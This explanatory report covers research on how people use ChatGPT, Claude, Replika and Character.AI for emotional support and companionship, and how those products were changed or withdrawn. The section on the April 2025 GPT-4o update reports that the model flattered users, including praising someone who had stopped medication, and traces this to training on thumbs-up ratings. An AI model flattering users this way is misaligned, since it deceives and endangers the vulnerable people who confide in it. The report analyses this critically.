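A list of topics written in advance can miss a use that nobody thought to include. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described another approach in *Clio* (2024), a paper about the company's system for studying conversations with Claude.

Clio derives its categories from the conversations instead of starting with a list. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Another program converts each summary into a string of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups similar summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title and a short description for each cluster, and the system discards clusters drawn from too few people. Clio sorts the remaining clusters into larger groups, so that an analyst can start with "education" and work down to, say, practice questions for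 nursing exams.

Clustering similar conversations helps a company find uses it did not expect, including prohibited ones. Anthropic discovered a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines this way. No single conversation looked suspicious, but the cluster contained a great many nearly identical ones. Because clusters depend on the data, however, they can change from month to month and make trends hard to follow, whereas OpenAI can count the same 24 topics every month.

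In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study what it called affective conversations, in which people talked to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. These included counselling, coaching, advice about other people, companionship and romantic role-play. Anthropic started with about 4.5 million conversations on Free and Pro accounts, removed requests for stories and other creative writing, and found 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9 per cent. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations.

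This looks close to OpenAI's 1.9 per cent, but the two companies measured slightly different things. OpenAI counted messages, while Anthropic counted whole conversations and used a broader category, since coaching can include a discussion of career plans. Claude's users also do far more programming. The agreement is still useful because two companies with different methods and customers both found that emotional talk was a small part of the traffic on a general-purpose chatbot.

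### Conversations that users donated

Outsiders can't check either company's figures against the original logs, but they can ask users for their own copies, because ChatGPT lets people download their entire history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper with the same title as OpenAI's. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The collection contains 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

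Personal use made up between 55 and 64 per cent of conversations in every country, while coursework and work each made up roughly a fifth. The researchers used Anthropic's categories, and in a hand-labelled check the model's labels matched a human's in 88 per cent of cases. But the participants had all signed up to a website for small paid online tasks. Many were students and few had office jobs, so the figures do not describe whole countries.

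Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also looked for clusters, much as Clio does, and found uses that are hard to see in OpenAI's broad topics, where questions about prayer and rashes can both count as practical guidance. Health and wellness was the largest cluster in India and Brazil, while in Pakistan it was translation between Urdu and English. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5 per cent of the Brazilian total. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan.

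Expressive conversations, in which people shared feelings, statements or reflections, seemed to have grown the most, from a few per cent to about a fifth, but the model that counted them was unreliable. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35 per cent of those the model had labelled expressive really were, though the model had identified 78 per cent of the truly expressive ones. If those rates are right, a measured share of 20 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 9 per cent (0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78), but this is a rough estimate because the check was small.

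One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that in nearly all of them people disclosed something personal and then asked for help with it, which explains the errors. One person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine did. Another described a long-distance relationship at length and asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India.

A classifier that must choose one topic for each message will often file personal conversations under something else. If a man tells ChatGPT about a ten-year feud with his sister and asks it to soften a letter to her, the message may well count as writing. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 per cent therefore probably understates how often people tell ChatGPT about their private lives, although it may be about right for messages about nothing else.

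Individual users also became more expressive over time. Among 449 users with long histories, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81 per cent of them. These figures come from the same unreliable classifier, so part of the increase may be people adding more background to ordinary requests. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that users may have learned that context brings better answers, or that newer models may encourage them to say more, but their data can't separate the two effects.

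### Why therapy can come first and still be 1.9 per cent

In April 2025, five months before the NBER paper, the *Harvard Business Review* published a ranking of 100 uses of generative AI by the writer Marc Zao-Sanders. Therapy and companionship came first. Other uses were more common than therapy in the logs, but many readers took the ranking to mean that therapy was the most common use of chatbots.

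Zao-Sanders collected his examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and Chatterji and colleagues thought they were probably unrepresentative. They were right that such examples are a poor measure of how often people do something, but forum posts do show what people found worth telling strangers about. Few people would post on Reddit that ChatGPT shortened an email, but someone who got through a divorce by talking to it every night may write several paragraphs.

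The share of chatbot use that concerns personal troubles can vary widely depending on whether one counts messages, users or forum posts. In an invented example, a thousand people each send 25 messages in a week, and a hundred of them send five messages each about their personal troubles. Those 500 messages are 2 per cent of the 25,000 sent, but they come from 10 per cent of the users. If 20 of those hundred people each write a forum post about the experience, and only ten of the thousand write one about any other use, two thirds of the posts are about personal troubles.

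Surveys add another measure, usually of whether people have ever done something or do it at least sometimes. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in November 2026 in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A teenager who tried a companion app once counts as much in that third as one who talks to it for hours a day. The survey also covered AI in general, including products made for companionship, and reached people under 18, whom OpenAI leaves out of its published figures. People may misremember or conceal what they do, but surveys can cover deleted conversations and other companies' products.

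A company can sensibly use the share of messages for each purpose to decide what to build, since that share shows where the company's computing power goes. But it doesn't reliably show who might come to harm, because an average over all users can hide a few people in trouble. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite, found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users.

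### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many of the users active in a given week showed signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The numbers of people in the table are based on the company's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

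| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The real data in the last row follow the same pattern as the invented example, with the share of users five times the share of messages. The shares in the first row can't be compared this way because OpenAI used a wider definition for messages, which included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The three groups also can't be added together, since one person may belong to all of them.

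OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the figures considerably. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false cases, two thirds of the total in the first row. Missed cases are just as possible, because people often hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. The estimates also cover only a single week. Different people will be in crisis the next week, so the number over a year must be higher, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

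OpenAI's estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In any group of 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some will write about it in whatever program they are using. The estimates matter for responsibility because OpenAI made them itself, so from October 2025 at the latest it could not claim it had no reason to expect suicidal users.

### Schoolwork: a use that OpenAI knew about

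OpenAI knew early on that students used ChatGPT for schoolwork. In January 2023, two months after the launch, it released a tool for detecting AI-written text and asked teachers for feedback. The tool recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written passages and mislabelled 9 per cent of human-written ones as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July.

*Washington Post* reporters sorted 458 WildChat queries in 2024 and found that 18 per cent were requests for homework help, according to Willison (2024). In the NBER study, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 per cent of messages, or about 1.8 billion a week at July 2025 volume. Among users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent 46 per cent of the messages. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he had expected young people to be heavier users but was surprised by the scale.

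The true figure for schoolwork is almost certainly higher than 10.2 per cent. The study left out schoolchildren who gave their real age, and in a Pew survey from late 2024, 26 per cent of American teenagers said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice as many as a year earlier. The category also covers only requests to explain or teach, so a student's request for a finished essay is probably counted as writing.

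Students' own logs give a better idea of what they want. In April 2025 Anthropic used Clio to examine 574,740 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In nearly half of them, students sought an answer or a finished piece of text with little discussion. Some asked for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and others wanted a text reworded so that plagiarism software wouldn't catch it. The rewording requests are hard to explain innocently, but the logs don't show whether a student asking for multiple-choice answers was cheating in a test or revising for one.

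OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, but the ban has little effect if nobody can detect violations. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in word choice that a computer can find but readers can't see, would have made detection possible.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on the problem at OpenAI, explained one method in a lecture in November 2022. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then draws one at random. Aaronson replaced the random draw with a calculation. The program combines a secret key with the last few words to produce a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then chooses the candidate with the largest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the candidate's probability.

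Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, so *p* is 0.5 for both, and the key gives "big" an *r* of 0.9 and "large" an *r* of 0.6. Squaring these gives 0.81 and 0.36, so the program writes "big". After other words the key would give different numbers, and the program would choose "large" just as often. Each word therefore keeps its normal probability across all texts, and the prose is no worse. But the program favours words with high values of *r*, and someone who has the key can work out *r* for every word in an essay. The values average one half in human writing and more in watermarked writing, and over several hundred words the difference becomes too large to be a coincidence. The method needs passages where the model had a real choice of words, so it works badly on very short answers or a list of the planets.

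In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool that had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, the tool was 99.9 per cent accurate when there was enough text. Nearly a third of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a competitor did not. In another survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one.

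OpenAI gave other reasons for holding back. People could defeat the watermark by translating the text into another language and back, or by having another company's model reword it. OpenAI also feared that detection would stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Both concerns are reasonable, and the first is partly a result of competition, because a watermark in one product sends determined cheats to another. But determined cheats can evade most rules, and many students would have pasted in ChatGPT's text unaltered. In 2023 OpenAI had also released a far less accurate detector, which didn't drive users away because it left ChatGPT's text unchanged. The reports don't prove that the fear of losing customers was decisive, but they show that OpenAI knew about the cheating, had a way to expose it and had measured how many customers it might lose by doing so.

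In July 2025 OpenAI introduced study mode instead. When a student switches it on, ChatGPT asks questions, gives hints and explains the material in steps before it offers an answer. This is useful to students who want to learn, and may well do them more good than a watermark, but students who want a finished essay quickly can switch it off. Study mode therefore let the company support a use it approved of without turning away the customers who broke its rules.

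### What OpenAI publishes and what it keeps

Logs record what people type but not what happens afterwards, so they don't show whether medical advice was correct, whether a student learned any algebra, or whether someone who mentioned suicide was alive a week later. ChatGPT's logs also leave out conversations in the many apps that other companies have built on OpenAI's models, including some companion apps.

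OpenAI releases only part of this incomplete record. The NBER paper gave a separate figure for relationships and personal reflection. Signals uses seven broad topics and combines that category with greetings and games under "self-expression", which was 7.5 per cent in the figures that Ma and colleagues used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether people now confide in ChatGPT more than they did in 2025.

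OpenAI has more detailed information. Its June 2026 report on adoption used a classifier with 53 categories, and *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) divided work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. The purpose of Signals explains the difference better than privacy does. When OpenAI (2026) launched the project, it presented it as a source of evidence for decisions about jobs, training and economic policy, and described learning and everyday life mainly as further benefits. Privacy is a weak explanation because 1.9 per cent of a monthly sample of 100,000 messages is about 1,900, and OpenAI already publishes topics for individual American states, some of which must rest on fewer messages.

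OpenAI also has an interest in how the numbers look. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* noted that the NBER paper appeared a few days after the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. A low figure for personal conversations was welcome to OpenAI at that moment, but that isn't evidence that anyone adjusted it. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) pointed out that the move from work to personal use might also help OpenAI's new advertising business, since people reveal more about themselves when they talk about their own lives.

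Chatterji and colleagues released the labels that their classifiers gave to 100,000 public WildChat messages so that others could test their method. They did not release the ChatGPT messages, and could hardly have done so without violating users' privacy. As a result, only OpenAI can recalculate the 1.9 per cent figure.

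## GPT-4o as a confidant, and what happened when it was withdrawn

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default language model from May 2024 until August 2025, which means much of the personal conversation in OpenAI's logs was with this model. Some people who confided in it found it warmer than its successors. In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made it too agreeable and undid the change within days. The company removed the model that August, restored it when users protested, and retired it in February 2026.

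### The April 2025 update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. Users soon posted examples, several of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). One user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These posts can't show how common such replies were, but OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

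In the same post, OpenAI explains how this happened. Its developers first train a model on examples of good answers. Then they give it prompts, score the answers it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

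OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to the signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in those weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave her job tomorrow to sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.675. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

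Ratings favour agreement partly because of when people give them. The buttons sit under the answer, so most people who press them do so before acting on the advice, when they know whether the answer was pleasant but not whether it was right. If the candle business fails, its owner is unlikely to return six months later to press thumbs-down. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

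### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testing | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
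| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had just trained the model to get good ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test whether or not it served them better.

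OpenAI therefore had to choose between encouraging figures and the unease of a few testers, and it chose the figures. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake. The choice is easier to understand than he suggests, because testers often dislike a change of tone that users go on to enjoy, and a company that gave way to every such complaint would release very little. But these testers had talked to the model at length, as someone who confides in it does, and OpenAI had no measurement that could have shown whether they were right.

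OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to announce even small updates. Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked whether OpenAI had told users who received the flattering answers that they had been talking to a faulty version.

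OpenAI explained the gap in its tests by acknowledging that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that "this wasn't a primary focus". A programmer who gets a sycophantic answer will often discover the error when the code fails, but someone who has stopped taking medication may experience such an answer as support and give it a thumbs-up. The safety evaluations mostly covered users who wanted to harm others, whereas here the user was the person in danger.

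The remark is weaker as an excuse. OpenAI had surveyed users in November 2024 about whether they considered ChatGPT a friend, and it had published research on emotional reliance a month before the update. OpenAI conceded in the post that this research had not yet become part of the release process. So some people at OpenAI knew about this use, but the company did not test for it.

### A trial of four weeks and a study of heavy users

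OpenAI carried out that research with the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss a daily personal question, such as what they were most grateful for, a daily impersonal question, such as how historical events had shaped technology, or subjects of their own choice.

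The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it and distress at being apart from it), and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

| Comparison | What decided who was in which group | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Chance | For the same time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent, but the advantage faded with heavy use |
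| Personal or freely chosen subjects | Chance | For the same time spent, people with personal subjects were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| More or less time per day | The participants | Heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent |
| Start and end of the trial | Nothing, as everyone used the chatbot | People were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less |

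The finding most relevant to emotional reliance, that heavy users fared worse, is only a correlation. Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, so the correlation can't simply be due to lonelier people talking more. But someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The changes over the whole month are even harder to interpret, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. The researchers say holidays or the time of year could explain them.

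Even the comparisons between voice and text are less reliable than one would expect from random assignment. People given the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. When the researchers compared people who had spent equal time, they were comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may already have been different sorts of people. The differences between voice and text were small in any case.

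The trial also provides little evidence about people who confide in ChatGPT for hours. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes a day. To study heavier use, OpenAI analysed its logs. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, requests for support, or pet names used by the model. The study focused on ChatGPT's more advanced voice feature and followed people who had been among its thousand heaviest users on at least one day.

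Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional signs were concentrated in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months most users' habits hardly changed, but a small group became steadily more emotional in their conversations. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in these people's lives had led to the change.

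Later experiments suggest that how a chatbot answers may matter more than whether people talk to one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with the kind of control group the MIT study lacked. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, although with so few participants it could have missed a small one.

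*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments on sycophancy. In a 2026 experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, sustained exposure to a sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their dealings with other people and less inclined to ask close friends and family for advice. Another, published in *Nature*, found that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic, especially when the user reveals some vulnerability. This is awkward for companies because warmth is much of what people who confide in a chatbot like about it.

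Longer studies usually can't assign participants at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained chatbot companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The finding agrees with the MIT correlation and has the same weakness, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

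### Chatbots as care infrastructure

Vecchione and colleagues argue that general-purpose chatbots have become part of the infrastructure of mental health care, meaning that people depend on them for support that clinics, insurers and friends do not provide. Companies did not design them for this and do not run them as health services. Over six months, the researchers followed 18 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They interviewed all 18, and eight kept diaries for four weeks.

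Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into confiding, as had some of the ChatGPT users Manoli and colleagues interviewed. One participant could not afford $200 for a therapy session, while a ChatGPT subscription cost about $20 a month. Some had friends but did not want to burden them again with the same complaint. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, heard similar reasons from 20 people they recruited in online forums about AI companions. One said therapists are not there when a person is sitting at home lonely, whereas ChatGPT "was there always".

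The participants mostly knew the risks. Several had written standing instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them, and one had told it to shut up when it kept asking questions. They carried on because they had nothing better, so Vecchione and colleagues conclude that warnings will achieve little. The researchers want companies to be answerable for the design of their products as well as for how they respond in a crisis. They argue that by the time a user mentions suicide, months of agreement from the chatbot may have deepened the person's reliance on it and confirmed a one-sided view of their troubles.

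This account explains better than the trial does why people who worry about a chatbot keep using it. Its claim about the companies' motives is less well supported. The researchers say that chatbots are "optimized" for engagement, but interviews with users can't show what a company optimises for. The best evidence is OpenAI's post-mortem, which shows that the company trained the model on ratings and used usage patterns in its tests, but not that anyone wanted users to become dependent. The sample was also small, and participants were chosen because they used chatbots for emotional purposes. The researchers acknowledge that they already believed existing regulation was inadequate when they began.

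If chatbots are infrastructure, their makers also have a duty to the people who depend on them and suffer when they change. One participant said that OpenAI had "lobotomized" the romantic companion he had spent months building on GPT-4o. He tried to recreate her on another company's chatbot but got only "a xerox of a Xerox".

### Replika's change in 2023

Luka, the company behind Replika, had already seen the effects of a sudden change to its chatbot. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. Luka had 20 days to meet the regulator's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults outside Italy who had paid for it.

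One of these adults had been talking to his Replika, Lily Rose, for three years and had "married" her in the app. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes how she suddenly began to rebuff him. When other users tried to flirt, their Replikas replied, "let's change the subject." Many users did not know why this had happened or whether the change was permanent. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

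Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, said that the company could not see how to make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone". The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that users responded by collecting the advertisements in which Replika had promised flirting and role-play. In late March the company let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the old version. Kuyda acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful", according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*.

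De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared users' Reddit posts from before and after the removal and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterwards. They attribute this to "identity discontinuity", users' feeling that the personality they had known was gone, even though the app still worked and the companion kept its name and face. In a separate survey of 101 active users, people on average felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The respondents had answered an invitation on Replika forums, so they were probably more devoted than most. The Reddit comparison has a similar limit, because upset people post more, but it does show that distress rose after the company's decision.

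### The removal and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had not sold GPT-4o as a companion, but users reacted to its removal in much the same way. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the new model the default and immediately removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI jokingly had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which some users did not find funny. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option for paying users.

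In September OpenAI began to pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, whichever one the user had selected, so people who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get answers from it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traces how this became a separate grievance. OpenAI wanted a more careful model to respond when someone might be in distress, but those were the conversations in which people most wanted GPT-4o.

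On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to adapt and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". According to the company, newer models had better personalities, with warmth and enthusiasm that users could adjust. It added that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

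With roughly 800 million weekly users, that could still mean several hundred thousand people a day. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since most users did not pay and so did not have the option.

OpenAI's announcement did not mention emotional reliance, although the year before, the company had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. By 2026 it also faced lawsuits over the deaths of people who had confided in GPT-4o. OpenAI may have retired the model mainly for the reasons it gave, but users who suspected another motive had some reason to.

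### What the protesters wanted

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. The most common reason was trust or a continuing relationship (37 per cent of these posts), followed by the model's style and the quality of its answers (31 per cent), users' rights (29 per cent), and the claim that nothing else could replace it (28 per cent).

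Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, had two people read 1,482 posts from the first nine days. Attachment appeared in about 27 per cent of them and dependence on the model for work in 13 per cent. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Rights came up in 28 per cent of the posts that complained of losing a choice, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Grief was not clearly more common in the posts about lost choice. Lai infers that the way OpenAI removed the model helped to turn private losses into a campaign. This is plausible, but the posts can't prove it, because people who complain about lost choices may be more inclined to talk about rights anyway.

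Both studies describe campaigners. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts and Wu from 6,270, a tiny fraction of the people who had used GPT-4o. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers a broader group, people posting on a general Reddit forum about ChatGPT. In the week of the GPT-5 launch, 27 per cent of posts there complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Emotional engagement figured in at least 30 per cent of these complaints, but made up only about 2 per cent of ordinary messages.

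Users also said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim across generations of GPT models and did not find that empathy was the difference. This doesn't prove users wrong about their own experience, since a new model can be just as kind by a clinical measure and still sound different from the one a person has talked to every night for a year.

Evidence from many services supports the idea that such changes do harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examined Reddit forums around 19 occasions when a company changed or closed an AI companion. According to a summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when the company gave users little help with the transition. The study measured the language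 of whole forums, so it can't show how many people became ill or how long they suffered.

### Two duties that pull apart

A chatbot company has reason to avoid fostering emotional reliance and to take care when ending it, and these aims can conflict. Keeping GPT-4o available would have spared its most attached users a loss, but it would have prolonged the attachment that OpenAI considered unhealthy.

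Some critics of the campaign treat the protests themselves as a sign of danger. One researcher, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its withdrawal. This concern has some merit, since people who depend on a product are not the best judges of whether the dependence is good for them. But if every protest counts as a symptom of dependence, no user can give the company a reason to reconsider. Many protesters also had ordinary complaints, such as losing a tool they worked with and had paid for.

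Medicine is a better model than either side's position. A doctor who decides that a long-prescribed sedative is doing more harm than good will usually stop it gradually and tell the patient why. How carefully a company withdraws a product should likewise depend on how long it has let people rely on it and how urgent the danger is. OpenAI was right to withdraw the sycophantic version of April 2025 within days and without notice, because it was dangerous for some users and nobody had used it for long. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI first removed it, yet the company gave most users no time to prepare.

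OpenAI handled the 2026 retirement better, with 15 days' notice and new settings for tone. Business customers had longer, and could keep GPT-4o in the custom versions of ChatGPT they had built until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A firm needs time to rebuild a tool, but someone who has confided in a model for a year could reasonably ask for as much time.

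Lai proposes planned endings for such models, with archives of past conversations, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. An archive costs little to provide and does not prolong users' reliance on the model. Continued access needs an end date that users know from the start, because it does prolong that reliance. Carrying a personality over may disappoint the people it is meant to help, as it disappointed the man with the copy of a copy. If it succeeds, it may also preserve their dependence.

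Companies can do more before people become attached, by choosing what to reward in training and testing for reliance before a launch. OpenAI also had early notice of how users would feel about an abrupt removal. In its November 2024 survey, nine months before it withdrew GPT-4o, both ordinary and heavy users indicated that changes to the model's voice or personality would distress them, heavy users slightly more so.

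## Character.AI, an entertainment product that teenagers used for companionship

OpenAI sold ChatGPT as an assistant, but some people confided in it. Character.AI was closer to companionship from the start because it offered conversation with invented people. The American company Character Technologies opened the service to the public in 2022. Users can talk to a language model playing a television character, a celebrity or a job interviewer, or create their own character by typing a name and a description.

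Character.AI called its product entertainment, and in a court filing of October 2026 it still described itself as an AI "entertainment platform", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It also placed a notice in each chat to remind users that everything the characters said was made up. But Noam Shazeer, one of its two founders, predicted on a podcast in 2023 that the product would be very helpful to people who were lonely or depressed. Garcia (2025), whose son died after months of using the app, cited two of Shazeer's 2023 interviews in her testimony to the US Senate.

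### What users said and what their chats contained

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared what Character.AI users said about their habits with what they had typed. The researchers used Prolific to recruit American adults who had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 1,131 completed the survey, and 237 of them also donated chat histories, totaling 4,664 conversations of about 100 messages each.

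The researchers defined companionship as emotional or personal engagement with a character and measured it in three ways. A negative number in the last column of the table means that companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively.

| Measure of companionship use | How common it was | Association with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from four options | 11.8% of all participants | −0.48 |
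| Participants' own description of their relationship with their most-used character | 51.0% of all participants | −0.32 |
| Share of donated conversations that a language model classed as companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

Few people named companionship as their main purpose, but half called their favourite character a friend, a partner or something similar. Even among those who said they came mainly for entertainment, about 80 per cent of donated conversations included emotional support.

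The figure of 92.9 per cent overstates how common companionship was, because donors gave about 20 conversations each and one was enough to count. A love scene between two knights could count even if the person writing it only wanted a good story, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that romance in role-play can simply be part of the plot. They also report that only 47.8 per cent of people with some other main purpose had a companionship conversation. Both figures can't be right unless the great majority of donors had chosen companionship as their main purpose, so one of them is probably a mistake. The participants' own descriptions are better evidence because people were writing about themselves rather than about characters. About 41 per cent of participants described a relationship that served several purposes at once. Most participants said they had come for entertainment, so the label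 was accurate in that respect, but it left out much of what they did.

The researchers measured well-being by asking about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being on average, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being on all three measures of companionship use. When companionship was a person's stated main purpose, its association with lower well-being was stronger among heavy users and among people who disclosed more about themselves. The other two measures did not clearly show either pattern.

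The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether companionship with a chatbot made people unhappy or whether they were unhappy already. People with fewer close friends and relatives were in fact more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. The study offers some evidence that chatbots don't make up for missing friends, since people with few close ties reported lower well-being whether or not they used characters as companions.

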